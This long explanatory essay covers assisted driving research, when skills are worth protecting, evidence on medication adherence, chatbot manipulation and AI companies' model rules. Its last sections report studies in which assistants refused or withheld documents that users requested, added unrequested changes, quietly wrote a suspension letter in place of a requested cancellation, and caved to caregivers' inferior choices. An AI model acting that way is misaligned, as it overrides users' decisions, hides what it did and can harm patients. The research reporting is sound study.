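Proximal State Nudging, the successor to Z-COACH, looks for situations that a person can learn from rather than whole skills. A situation, or state, might be the car's position and speed as it enters a bend. The method first estimates how well the person would do from that state with help and without it. The difference is the state's learnability:

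φ(s) = E[R with help, starting from s] − E[R without help, starting from s]

R is the reward, a score for how well the task goes, and E means the expected average. On a straight road, a driver does well with or without help, so the difference is small. If the car is already spinning towards a wall, she may crash either way, so it is small again. The difference is large when help turns a likely failure into a success. The method rescales φ to lie between 0 and 1.

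Next, it considers several paths the car could take and gives each a score:

J(path) = w₁ · (average φ along the path) + w₂ · R(path)

The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much learning and performance count, and Srivastava and colleagues set both to 0.5. For example, if the safest line through a bend has an average φ of 0.2 and a reward of 0.8, it scores 0.5. A wider line with a φ of 0.7 and a reward of 0.6 scores 0.65, and a reckless line with a φ of 0.8 and a reward of 0.1 scores 0.45. The car steers towards the wider line because it scores highest, which gives the driver something to learn without much more danger.

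Finally, the method reduces the help where there is most to learn. If h is the usual share of control that the machine takes, its share in state s is

h · (1 − φ(s))

With h = 0.8, the machine takes 64% of the control where φ is 0.2 but only 24% where φ is 0.7. At 24%, the driver can see what her own steering does. The method physically moves the car towards places the driver might not have chosen, so despite its name it isn't a nudge in the usual sense.

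The weak point is the assumption that a large gap between performance with and without help means the person is ready to learn. A strong enough helper can rescue a complete beginner from a situation far too difficult for her. The gap would then be large because the machine did everything, and reducing its help would be the wrong response.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Half drove a racing track and half practised parallel parking. In each task, ten people used Proximal State Nudging, ten used ordinary blended control with the machine contributing 80%, and ten practised alone. Everyone drove without help before and after practising.

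On the racing track, people who had practised with Proximal State Nudging improved their unaided lap times about five times as much as people who had practised with blended control. Compared with people who practised alone, they had less than half as many collisions during practice, and their driving became smoother and more like an expert's.

However, the people who practised alone improved their lap times significantly more. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that these people concentrated on speed and neglected other aspects of good driving. That may be true, but the researchers had asked for each lap to be completed as quickly as possible, so the people who practised alone did better at the assigned task. If crashes in a simulator do no harm, a learner who only wants to go faster may be better off without the helper.

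In the parking task, Proximal State Nudging led to larger average gains than practising alone or with blended control. The differences were clear mostly when people parked from a starting angle they hadn't practised, where the gain was more than seven times that of blended control. This is encouraging, since someone who has learned to park should be able to do it from a new angle, but the sevenfold figure applies only to that unpractised angle. During practice, people using the method had less than 60% as many collisions as those who practised alone, though blended control was safer still.

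The tested version was also simpler than the full method. The learnability estimates came from other novices and stayed fixed throughout the session, so the car couldn't adjust for a driver who had already mastered a bend. In the parking task, the reward was the same for every path, so only learnability affected where the car steered people.

The experiments tested whether help got in the way of learners gaining a skill in sessions of about an hour. Although the paper's subtitle refers to reducing skill atrophy, the experiments didn't measure whether experienced drivers would keep their skill over years of assistance, or whether the learners could still park well a week later. Srivastava and colleagues name longer studies of retention as a next step.

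### When a skill is worth protecting

Practice takes time, and reducing help can lead to more mistakes, so a designer shouldn't try to preserve every skill. If the worker's software reliably exports her files, she loses little by forgetting where the export command is. Any one of three reasons can justify protecting a skill.

The first is that the helper may fail when the person needs to carry on. Catherine Menon, another of the experts quoted by the Science Media Centre, says this could happen in hospitals through cyber-attacks or compromised computer systems. How much practice this justifies depends on how likely a failure is, how much harm it would do and whether there would be time to relearn the skill. A worker who forgets a command can look it up, whereas a pilot can't relearn to fly by hand during a dive. Sometimes a different skill is more worth protecting. A man who can't lift a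 bottle without his robot arm will get more from knowing how to restart it or call for help than from extra steering practice.

Failures can also go unnoticed. Sánchez describes a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time and couldn't easily tell how well it worked overall, so a designer can't assume that people will know when to fall back on their own skill.

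A person may also value the skill itself. An amateur racing driver wants to drive well, so a car that drives for her defeats the purpose. The helper should ask which skills a person values, because someone may want to improve her French and not care whether she can still do long division. If she would rather have the answer than the practice, withholding it for the sake of her skill is hard to defend unless one of the other reasons applies.

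The third reason is that she has to judge the helper's work. In its account of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, Anthropic points out that people will still need the skill to catch errors as AI writes more code. The programmers who had used AI did worst on the questions that tested this skill.

Skill gives only partial protection against bad advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers made the suggestions wrong far more often than a real system's would be, so the effect may not be the same size in a clinic. Training people about AI may not solve the problem either. In another trial, doctors with 20 hours of training on AI still reasoned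 less accurately when a language model gave them faulty advice.

Sánchez recommends that clinicians form their own view before they consult the system and then look into any disagreement. A helper can support this by showing its diagnosis only after the doctor has recorded hers. She gets some practice on every case, and if the diagnoses differ, she has a reason to check both.

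## A worked case: patients who miss their medicines

The patient with two daily pills takes one at breakfast but misses the evening one several times a week. A dispenser that records when its lid opens would show the pattern within a fortnight. It wouldn't show why he misses the pill, and the reason determines whether a prompt would help him, annoy him or make him ill.

### Why he misses the evening pill

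At least five common reasons could leave the same record.

| Reason | What may be happening | What would probably help |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | He means to take it but falls asleep in front of the television | A reminder, or an earlier dose |
| Cost | He skips pills so that the packet lasts until payday | A cheaper drug, or help with the price |
| Side effects | The pill leaves him drowsy during his one hour with his family | A different dose, time or drug |
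| Doubt | He feels well and doesn't believe he needs it | A conversation about what the drug does |
| Routine | He works late shifts and no two evenings are alike | A once-daily drug, or a dose tied to something he does every day |

A reminder clearly suits the man only if he is forgetting his pill. If he skips it because it makes him unsteady, an alarm that gets him to take it every night could lead to a fall. If he skips it to make the packet last, he already knows he is missing doses.

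Forgetting is common. In *Adherence to adjuvant endocrine therapy in breast cancer* (2026), a study at one Australian centre, 31% of patients reported forgetting their hormone treatment. Forgetting was also the most common barrier in other studies that used the same questionnaire. But patients may find it easier to admit forgetting than to tell a doctor that they doubt the prescription.

The World Health Organization groups the influences on whether patients take their medicines into five kinds: the patient's social and economic circumstances, the treatment, the illness, the health system and the patient himself. Only the last is about the patient himself, so a helper that treats every missed dose as his fault will usually be wrong about the cause.

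The timing of the missed doses can help narrow down the cause. If they cluster in the week before payday, cost is a more likely reason than forgetting. If he skips the pill only when his daughter visits, a better guess is that it makes him drowsy. The helper can then ask factual questions, such as whether he has enough tablets left and how he feels an hour after taking one.

### From compliance to adherence

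Doctors used to call how far a patient followed instructions "compliance", but many now prefer "adherence". Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, quote the World Health Organization's 2003 definition, which compares a patient's behaviour with "agreed recommendations from a health-care provider".

The word "agreed" gives the patient a say in the plan. If he never accepted the evening pill, then leaving it in the box is a disagreement with his doctor that the two of them need to discuss. If he did accept it, the helper can call the missed doses a mistake by the standard of his own decision. The definition also makes whoever wrote the plan partly responsible, since a plan he could never have kept to was a poor one.

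However, a patient who agrees to take a pill at the end of a ten-minute appointment may just want to go home, or may not yet know that it will make him drowsy. Despite the new word, an adherence score still counts a missed dose the same way whether the patient forgot it or decided against it.

His agreement also partly settles whether the helper may interfere. If he accepted the plan and asked for reminders, the helper has his consent to send them. But agreeing to take a pill doesn't give the helper permission to report him to his doctor or his daughter, so it needs to get that separately.

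### A combined pill and a monitored bottle

Suppose he does want to take the pill. His doctor can fit the treatment to the way he lives, or try to change his evening routine. Two large trials with people who had recently had heart attacks show that these strategies can have different results.

*Polypill Strategy in Secondary Cardiovascular Prevention* (Castellano, Pocock and colleagues, 2022) reports the SECURE trial, which simplified the treatment. Patients in seven European countries received either a single pill containing aspirin, a blood-pressure drug and a cholesterol drug, or usual care, in which doctors prescribed according to the guidelines. *Effect of Electronic Reminders, Financial Incentives, and Social Support on Outcomes* (2017) describes HeartStrong, an American trial that kept the drugs the same and tried to change patients' behaviour with a combination of electronic pill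 bottles, lottery prizes and social support.

| | SECURE: combined pill | HeartStrong: bottles, lottery and support |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,499, average age 76 | 1,509, average age 61 |
| Length | About 3 years | 12 months |
| Adherence | 74.1% reported high adherence at two years, against 63.2% with usual care | 0.46 on average, against 0.42 with usual care (not a significant difference) |
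| Health | 9.5% had a heart attack, stroke, urgent artery procedure or cardiovascular death, against 12.7% | No significant difference in deaths and returns to hospital for heart or artery disease |

In SECURE, there was one fewer serious event for every 32 patients who got the combined pill. In HeartStrong, deaths and hospital returns occurred at 1.04 times the usual-care rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.52, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit or a considerable harm. It also can't show whether one of its three parts would have done better alone. Still, only about a fifth of the people the researchers contacted joined, and they were probably keener than most. Bottles and prizes didn't clearly help these patients, so they may not do much for everyone else.

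### How much of the benefit came from taking more pills

The figures from SECURE don't fit well with the idea that a simpler treatment prevented heart attacks by leading people to take more of their medicine.

Castellano and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highly adherent patients had a 27% lower cardiovascular risk than patients with low adherence. Suppose high adherence lowers everyone's risk by that much. If 63.2% of people are highly adherent, the average risk is 1 − 0.27 × 0.632 = 0.83 of what it would be if nobody were. If 74.1% are, it is 1 − 0.27 × 0.741 = 0.80. The combined pill should then have cut events by about 4%, but the cut in the trial was 24%.

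If patients in the combined-pill group were taking more of their cholesterol drug, their cholesterol should have been lower, but after two years cholesterol and blood pressure were almost the same in both groups. The combined-pill group also had stronger prescriptions on the whole. Nearly 92% received the higher of the trial's two doses of the cholesterol drug, while only 40% of the usual-care group took a high-potency drug of that type.

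Castellano and colleagues suggest that levels were already fairly low at the start, and that extra aspirin would prevent clots without affecting either measurement. That is possible, but chance could also explain the result, because the trial's confidence interval includes a reduction as small as 4%. According to Medical Brief, Louise Bowman of the University of Oxford noted that 14% of patients withdrew and called the trial's statistical power "rather limited". Patients also knew which treatment they were getting and reported their own adherence, and about 30% had no adherence score at two years. The experts who judged whether each event counted didn't know which treatment each patient had received, so the health result is more trustworthy than the adherence result.

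Total deaths hardly differed, at 115 with the combined pill and 117 with usual care. There were 23 fewer cardiovascular deaths but 21 more from other causes, mainly cancer. The researchers point out that someone who doesn't die of a heart attack can die of something else. But that could explain the whole difference only if nearly everyone the pill saved died of another cause during the trial, so chance probably played a part here too. *Management of Acute Coronary Syndrome in Elderly Patients* reports that the trial found a 33% reduction in mortality, but that figure applies only to cardiovascular deaths.

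Earlier evidence was mixed. *The polypill in cardiovascular prevention* describes an analysis by Rao and colleagues that pooled trials published up to early 2021. Combined pills reduced cardiovascular events by 30% in people who hadn't yet had one, but showed no benefit in people who had. SECURE is therefore the main reason to offer a combined pill after a heart attack. Guidelines now say doctors should consider it, although it isn't yet sold in many European countries.

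### Other ways to fit the treatment to the patient

A combined pill helps only if someone makes one with the right drugs in it. Even in SECURE, about 94% of the combined-pill group took another anti-clotting drug. It might be simpler for the doctor of the man with two pills to prescribe a version he takes once a day. Castellano and colleagues note that studies have repeatedly linked more frequent doses and more complicated treatments to lower adherence.

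He may not need a new drug. He already takes a pill reliably at breakfast, so if his pharmacist confirms that he can safely take both pills then, he can move the evening one next to the cereal. This is easy to try, and after a month the dispenser's record would show whether it had worked. It also relies on a habit that he will keep if the dispenser breaks or he goes on holiday without it. If he learned to wait for an alarm instead, he might do worse on those days than he did before he had one.

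Packaging can help as well. The Australian breast cancer paper mentions a study in which 97% of patients had enough medicine for at least 80% of days. Every patient got tablets in blister packs, so the study can't show how many would have done as well without them. Having enough tablets also doesn't prove that patients took them.

A long-acting injection goes furthest, because it removes the daily task. Drug Topics, a magazine for pharmacists, presents long-acting treatments as an option for patients who struggle with daily pills. An injection that lasts three months would replace about 90 evening pills with one appointment. But if it causes side effects, he can't stop the treatment the next day, and if he misses the appointment, he loses three months of treatment rather than one dose. So his doctor needs firmer agreement from him for an injection than for a change of packet.

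### Reminders, payments and nudges

The evidence on reminders conflicts. The breast cancer paper cites an analysis of 16 trials in which text messages raised adherence to long-term medicines by 17.8 percentage points. It also cites a trial of text reminders for hormone treatment that found no improvement. *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management* describes TEXTMEDS, an Australian trial that sent personalised messages to heart patients. Among 1,424 people, the messages changed neither adherence nor cholesterol after 12 months.

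One likely reason for the disagreement is how long the trials lasted and what they measured. The 16 trials were mostly short and relied heavily on patients' own reports. *Digital and artificial intelligence-assisted medication management for older adults with chronic diseases* (2026) includes another trial of this kind, in which daily texts raised scores on an eight-point adherence questionnaire from 3.8 to 6.2 within six weeks. By then, patients know what answer the researchers hope for and may overstate how regularly they take their pills. They may also really take more pills at first, then stop noticing the texts by the sixth month.

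Some longer trials have found large effects. *Effectiveness of M-Health Interventions to Improve Medication Adherence in People with Schizophrenia* (2026) reviewed 14 trials, 10 of which reported better adherence. In the most successful trial, which combined a monitoring device with a phone app, average adherence over 12 months was 77.7%, compared with 23.4% in the control group. However, the size and durability of the benefit varied a great deal.

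Aiming reminders at the people who need them may help. ADHERE-ASCVD, a trial that appeared in August 2026, sent digital messages to patients already behind with their statins, a type of cholesterol drug. ConsultantLive reported that the reminders improved refills and adherence. A trial that texts everyone includes many people who never miss a dose, and others who miss doses because of cost or side effects. If 30 in 100 patients forget their pills and a reminder works for half of those, texting everyone helps 15 people and interrupts the other 85 without helping them.

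Talking to patients hasn't been a reliable remedy. *Consultation-based interventions to optimize medication adherence in primary care* (2026) pooled 41 trials, with 26,114 patients in total, that tested help a clinician could give in an ordinary appointment. It found no significant effect on adherence to medicines that prevent heart disease or treat osteoporosis. Adherence improved in diabetes and lung disease, but those results didn't hold up when the reviewers varied their analysis.

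*Enhancing Medication Adherence in Older Adults* (2025) is more encouraging, since most of its 128 studies reported better adherence. Only 3.2% of the programmes used rewards, so it provides little evidence on whether paying people works. Better adherence is also only a step towards better health. *Effects of using medication reminder technologies by home-dwelling older citizens* (2026) excluded studies that measured adherence alone, because funders also need to know the devices' other effects, such as whether people can go on living independently.

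If the man with the dispenser says he forgets, a reminder is still a sensible first step. The dispenser detects whether he has opened the lid, so it can stay silent on the evenings when he remembers. This avoids redundant prompts, which people learn to ignore in Steyvers and Mayer's model. If a month of reminders makes no difference, a louder alarm probably won't help, and the helper should go back to asking why he misses the pill.

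### Advice that allows for missed doses

His doctor faces a related problem. The best treatment for a patient who takes every dose may not be the best one for this patient. Suppose that one regimen is worth 10 points of health if he follows it, but he would follow it only half the time. A simpler regimen is worth 8, and he would follow it 80% of the time. If missed treatment is worth nothing, then

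0.5 × 10 = 5

0.8 × 8 = 6.4

and the simpler regimen is better for him.

A reminder would have to raise his adherence from 50% to above 64% to make the 10-point regimen worth more than 6.4. An increase of 4 percentage points, as in HeartStrong, would raise its value only to 5.4, while the 17.8 points from the analysis of text messages would raise it to almost 6.8. The choice between simplifying his treatment and reminding him therefore depends on which of those studies his case resembles.

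People who don't follow advice usually do something else, though, and that may be worth more than nothing. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet build this into their model. They assume that a person follows the recommendation with probability θ and otherwise goes back to a baseline, which is whatever they did before:

behaviour = θ · recommendation + (1 − θ) · baseline

In the simplest case, where each day's treatment has a separate effect, the values combine in the same way. If the patient's baseline is worth b, the 10-point regimen yields 5 + 0.5b and the 8-point regimen yields 6.4 + 0.2b.

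| Value of what he does otherwise | 10-point regimen, followed 50% of the time | 8-point regimen, followed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 7.6 |

The more ambitious regimen is better when b is above about 4.7. If he misses the evening pill but still gets most of the benefit from the morning one, his doctor has less reason to settle for the simpler treatment.

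When one day's choice affects the next, following good advice some of the time can be worse than ignoring it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show this with a small example that could represent a new treatment. The recommended path goes through an unfamiliar situation in which the old habit does harm. In one version, the old practice is worth 0.5, and the new advice is worth 0.55 to someone who always follows it. Someone who follows it half the time gets only 0.275, because she often starts on the new path and then reverts to the old habit when it does harm. She has to follow the advice at least 95% of the time to do as well as she did with the old practice.

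Clonidine lowers blood pressure, but stopping it suddenly can make blood pressure rise dangerously, so a patient who often runs out might have been safer with a weaker drug. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss from ignoring how often people follow advice can be arbitrarily large. An adviser who takes this into account and knows what the person would do without advice never makes the result worse, because she can always recommend that the person carry on as before.

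Their main model gives θ the same value for every recommendation, so comparing the two regimens requires one of their extensions, in which some advice is easier to follow than other advice. The model also treats the reasons for not following advice as unknown. That simplifies the algorithm, but a doctor who can ask the patient for his reasons should do so. In a study they cite of Alibaba's warehouses, workers sometimes ignored a program's choice of box because they could see that an item would fold. The patient may likewise know something about the pill that his doctor doesn't.

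Tailoring advice this way can also become silent compensation. If the doctor guesses that a patient won't manage two pills and mentions only the simpler regimen, he never learns that a better one exists. Her guess may be based on his age or address rather than anything he has done. She can avoid this by describing both regimens, explaining how much the better one depends on the evening dose, and asking which he thinks he could keep up.

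### What patients and clinicians said about an AI nudge

Sumner, Bundele and colleagues (2023), in *Developing an Artificial Intelligence-Driven Nudge Intervention to Improve Medication Adherence*, asked 10 patients and 10 clinicians at a Singapore hospital about a system that would choose different nudges for different people. Nobody had built it yet, so the answers show what people expected to like. The patients' average age was 74 and the clinicians' was 33.

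Both groups welcomed reminders and calls from staff. One patient described phone calls as old-fashioned but valued the human contact, and another said he wanted to know why he was taking a medicine. Several worried about being overwhelmed. One said that people get a dozen messages a day and "we just delete it or ignore it".

Clinicians rated home delivery highly, but patients said it was for people who couldn't get about. They preferred to collect their medicines in person so that they could see the doctor, get some exercise and check that the pharmacist had given them the right medicine. A hospital's computer would class a 74-year-old man's trip across town for tablets as an inefficient habit. One of the example nudges, signing him up for delivery unless he objected, would have replaced a trip he was glad to make.

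Clinicians and patients also disagreed about rewards. Clinicians expected rewards to work, and one patient thought people would appreciate something extra, but most patients disliked the idea. Of those who objected, one compared it to being treated like a child, and another said he would assume such an offer was a phone scam. Their objection was more about dignity than money, because they saw taking their medicine as their own responsibility and a prize as the wrong reason to do it.

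Twenty interviews at one hospital are too few to establish what most patients want, but they show that clinicians can misjudge it and that asking ten patients is enough to discover the mistake.

### Support with a penalty attached

Clinics in South Africa have combined encouragement with pressure through adherence clubs, which are groups of about 30 people with HIV who are doing well on treatment. Members meet briefly for a symptom check, counselling and a two-month supply of medicine, and avoid the long queues at the main clinic. If a member misses a session and doesn't send a "buddy" within five days, the club can return them to ordinary care.

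In *'At this [adherence] club, we are a family now'* (2019), Mukumbang, van Wyk and colleagues tested two explanations for why members keep taking their medicine. One was that the group gives them support, knowledge and confidence. The other was that they fear losing the short waits and are "coerced" by the club's rules. The researchers concluded that both played a part, but described the pressure as a nudge. In *Unravelling how and why the Antiretroviral Adherence Club Intervention works (or not)* (2019), the same team applied both explanations to another Cape Town clinic and reached a similar conclusion.

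"Nudge" is too mild a word for a rule that takes something away. Former members still get their medicine at the clinic, but a longer queue can cost them a morning's pay, and the people who miss sessions may be those who can least afford to lose it. Returning them to the slower service also removes help just when their missed sessions suggest they need more.

Neither study can separate the effects of the support and the rules. Each followed only two clubs, and the interviews included six patients at one clinic and seven at the other. Clubs also admit people who already attend and take their medicine reliably, so good results are partly due to who was allowed to join.

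Staff at one of the clinics found a gentler way to improve attendance. Sessions were due to start at 8 a.m., which made members late for work, so the counsellors began at 7 a.m. instead. Clinics that want fewer missed sessions could look for changes like this before relying on the threat of exclusion.

### When a chatbot's prompt becomes manipulation

A chatbot can send reminders, answer questions and adjust its wording to the patient, but these abilities also give it more ways to pressure him. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) proposes six principles for telling a nudge from manipulation in a chatbot for people recovering from strokes. The messages in this table apply those principles to the evening pill.

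| Principle | Acceptable message | Manipulative message |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the choice open | It's time for your evening pill. Now, or in half an hour? | Take it now or your treatment will fail. |
| Explain the purpose | You and your doctor planned an evening dose, and the lid hasn't opened yet. | You should take your pill. |
| Tell the truth | This pill helps to control your blood pressure. | Nine in ten patients like you never miss a dose. (Nobody has counted.) |
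| Keep claims in proportion | Taking it regularly lowers your risk of a stroke. | Take it and you'll never have another stroke. |
| Don't exploit fear or guilt | If it makes you drowsy, your pharmacist may be able to help. | If you skip it, you're letting your family down. |
| Serve his own goals | You wanted to be well enough for your garden. | You must hit 100% this month. |

Most of these distinctions are easy to accept, but some messages in the right-hand column are worse than others. Inventing a statistic is deceptive, whereas "You should take your pill" is merely curt. Marsfeldt and colleagues say their bad examples lead to exclusion under the European Union's AI Act. By their own account, however, the Act prohibits deception and the exploitation of vulnerable people only when these materially distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm, and a curt reminder falls far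 short of that. The six principles are more useful as a checklist for writing decent messages than as a test of what is legal, and Marsfeldt and colleagues don't test them on patients in the paper.

The six principles also don't cover how often to send a message. Forty truthful, polite reminders in one evening would satisfy all of them and still wear someone down until they gave in.

European law gives designers another reason to word a chatbot's replies carefully, because a chatbot that corrects a patient's treatment is more likely to count as a medical device and need approval than one that only retrieves information. Suppose a patient asks whether he is supposed to take his blood thinner in the morning. The chatbot could retrieve information by replying that his record lists it for noon, or correct his treatment by telling him that he is wrong and should take it at noon. A company that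 wants to avoid the expense of approval may prefer the vaguer first reply, even if a confused patient would be safer with the direct one.

### Where medicines differ from menus

A missed dose can do far more harm than a slow click, so a prompt about a pill can be worth giving at a much lower chance of success than a prompt about a hotkey. But a mistaken prompt is also more dangerous. If the man has already taken his pill from a different packet, repeated prompts from the dispenser could persuade him to take it twice. Before urging a late dose, the helper needs to know what the drug is and how long he can safely leave between doses.

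The helper also can't accommodate him on its own, as software can when it rearranges a menu, because only a clinician can decide whether his evening pill may move to the morning. She shares responsibility for the plan and has to be able to see what is going wrong with it, which takes staff as well as software. The clinicians in Singapore agreed that the pharmacy should run a system for following up missed medicines, but said that the pharmacy lacked the time, resources and access to the data. If a dispenser sends alerts that nobody reads, the patient may wrongly believe that someone is watching over him.

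For a few diseases, missed doses can also harm other people. HIV treatment makes a person less likely to infect a partner, and erratic treatment can produce resistant strains. Protecting others therefore gives a clinic a non-paternalistic reason to follow up missed doses of HIV medicine, but not of blood pressure medicine, because high blood pressure isn't contagious.

The most important difference is that the patient may reject the treatment's aim. The office worker always wanted her file saved, but a man of 85 may prefer being alert in the evenings to living a little longer. If he understands the risk and can make the decision, skipping the pill isn't an inefficient habit, and better reminders won't help him get what he wants. The helper should stop prompting him and ask whether it may tell his doctor what he has decided. A doctor who doesn't know this may see that his blood pressure is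 still high, conclude that the drug is too weak and prescribe a stronger one.

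## Applying this to assistants that talk and remember

A pill dispenser can record that a patient skipped his evening pill, but ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants can also talk the decision over with him. They run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, and many now keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next.

Suppose the office worker spends half an hour every Friday copying figures from 40 emailed invoices into a spreadsheet. Unlike a program that logs clicks, an assistant with access to her email and files could recognise the whole task, remember that she did the same thing last Friday, and ask why she does it by hand.

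The assistant could also do the copying itself, so she would have no new method to learn. The break-even formula still applies, but L becomes the time she spends explaining the task, and T_new becomes the time she spends checking the result. If she takes 45 seconds to copy an invoice and 15 seconds to check one, she saves 20 minutes a week and recovers an hour of explaining in three weeks. She would save more time by not checking, but then a wrong figure could stay in the accounts for months.

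An assistant that sees more of someone's life than a dispenser does also has more to misread. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects 118 public reports of how assistants handled a user's history or a change of direction. In one, an assistant brought up a user's earlier remark about sleeping badly when it refused an unrelated technical request. It kept treating the remark as relevant after the user asked it to proceed.

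### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the rules the company wants its models, including those behind ChatGPT, to follow. It ranks instructions by source. A few fixed rules rank highest, followed by OpenAI's system messages, then instructions from the developer building a product on the model, and then the user's. Guidelines rank lowest, and the user's history or other context can override them without an explicit instruction. OpenAI puts as many rules as possible at this lowest level to "avoid being paternalistic". When two instructions of equal rank conflict, the model should follow the later one.

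When OpenAI introduced the February 2025 version, it asked models to work out the user's goals and give critical feedback when appropriate, without steering anyone towards an agenda. That version also let models push back politely when a request conflicts with the user's best interests. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI warned against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a further update on August 18, 2026 that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. A user who insists that no faster method exists may be relying on such a premise.

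Anthropic published a constitution for its assistant Claude in January 2026, asking it to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and work. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concern but should then do it the user's way. Anthropic also asks Claude to give weight to a person's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and to avoid fostering reliance that the person wouldn't endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, unless she has said she wants to improve.

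Suppose the worker tells her assistant that she wants to keep copying the invoices by hand and only needs it to check her totals. Under both companies' rules, the assistant could mention that it can do the copying, and would then check the totals. Under OpenAI's ranking, it follows her latest instruction unless something of higher rank conflicts with it. Anthropic's constitution also has Claude consider what she would endorse on reflection. This gives Claude more reason to bring up the copying if she has complained about working late on Fridays, but also more opportunity to misjudge what she would endorse.

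Her preference isn't final under either set of rules if her employer supplies the assistant. A company that builds its own tool on OpenAI's models could instruct it to recommend automation to everyone, and that instruction would take priority over her preference. Anthropic also lets businesses adjust how Claude behaves, as long as they don't turn it against the people using it.

These documents describe what the companies intend. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, so a designer has to test how an assistant behaves.

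### When an old pattern outweighs a new request

An assistant can adapt so closely to a person's past that it resists her when she changes. It lets the picture it has built up of her override her current instruction, although she never authorised this. Yang calls this "relational schema lock-in", or history lock-in for short. It resembles sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, except that the assistant defers to her past self.

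To test for it, Yang had six models each talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive, who had removed a senior employee called Alex four months earlier. Depending on the run, the executive was sure the removal was right, wavered, or came to regret it. The executive then changed position without explanation and asked for a document that contradicted the conversation, such as an offer to take Alex back.

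Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the document in 4 of its 45 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 26, GLM-5 in 34, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1-Pro in 44 each, and GPT-5.5 in all 45. When five of the models received the same requests without the history, they wrote all 130 documents. Models that objected but still wrote the document were counted as having written it, so these figures measure withholding rather than disagreement. Claude usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. A careful colleague might also ask about such a sudden reversal, but Claude could have written the letter and included its question with it, as Anthropic's own bug example recommends.

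Of the 197 documents that models wrote for the executive, 71 contained changes that nobody had requested, such as an added apology. In a second scenario, a founder discussed taking a company public, decided to keep it private and asked for an email to the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision. Of the rest, 45 withheld the email and 36 replaced the decision with a pause, a delay or a plan to resume later.

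When the simulated executive invited the models that had complied to comment, they too took a position based on the earlier conversation, in 268 of 270 responses. The models therefore differed mainly in whether they acted on that position uninvited.

Yang next tested how people respond. In a simulated investment, 360 participants worked with an assistant on a letter supporting a startup, learned that a leading investor had withdrawn $6,000, and decided to pull out completely. They then asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang had scripted its replies.

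| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% |
| Openly resisted, citing their shared history | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% |
| Questioned the decision in general terms | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Questioned it using the participant's own earlier reason | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% |
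| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |

The last reply had the largest effect on what people sent, and they hardly noticed it. They rated this assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than the one that simply complied. Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 11 said they wanted to cancel and 34 said they wanted to suspend. But Yang asked them only after they had sent the letter, so the 34 may have adopted the assistant's decision as their own.

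Asking permission reduced sending about as much as open resistance did, which complicates the advice that a helper should ask before it interferes. But people who were asked had to repeat their instruction before they saw a draft, and some may have dropped out at that step. Others may have had good reason to reconsider. Even when the assistant complied at once, 43.3% of participants later said they would rather suspend than cancel, so many of them hadn't firmly decided. An assistant can avoid the extra step by providing what the person asked for alongside the question.

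In one case from the public reports, a programmer who wanted to learn how a project fitted together told an assistant at the start not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. Unlike the simulated executive, the programmer had authorised the refusal in advance, as does the worker who asks the software on Monday to disable her menu for a month.

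Yang's experiments used history from a single long conversation, and no one has yet tested whether stored notes have the same effect from one month to the next. The risk is that an assistant that has noted that the worker likes to copy invoices by hand may argue with her when she asks it to take over.

### When the person asking isn't the patient

Assistants can also be too quick to give a person what they want now, and someone else may bear the consequences. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that advise people caring for a child, an ageing parent or an animal in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*. They built 450 cases from clinical guidelines and professional reference materials. Each case had a recommended action and an inferior one.

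A model playing the caregiver then talked to the assistant for up to five turns. In some conversations the caregiver only asked for advice, and in others they wanted the inferior action, but the facts about the patient stayed the same. Another model judged whether the advice had become inappropriate. The table covers only cases in which the assistant's first answer to a neutral question was appropriate.

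| Assistant | Inappropriate by turn five, no stated preference | Inappropriate by turn five, caregiver wants the inferior action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Most of the assistants resisted at first but gave in when the caregiver persisted. Claude Sonnet 5 had failed in 7.1% of cases after its first reply and in 42.0% after one follow-up. In one conversation, it offered an unnecessary acid-reducing drug for a baby who was spitting up, while continuing to object on clinical grounds. Voicing objections therefore doesn't protect the patient if the assistant still recommends the wrong treatment.

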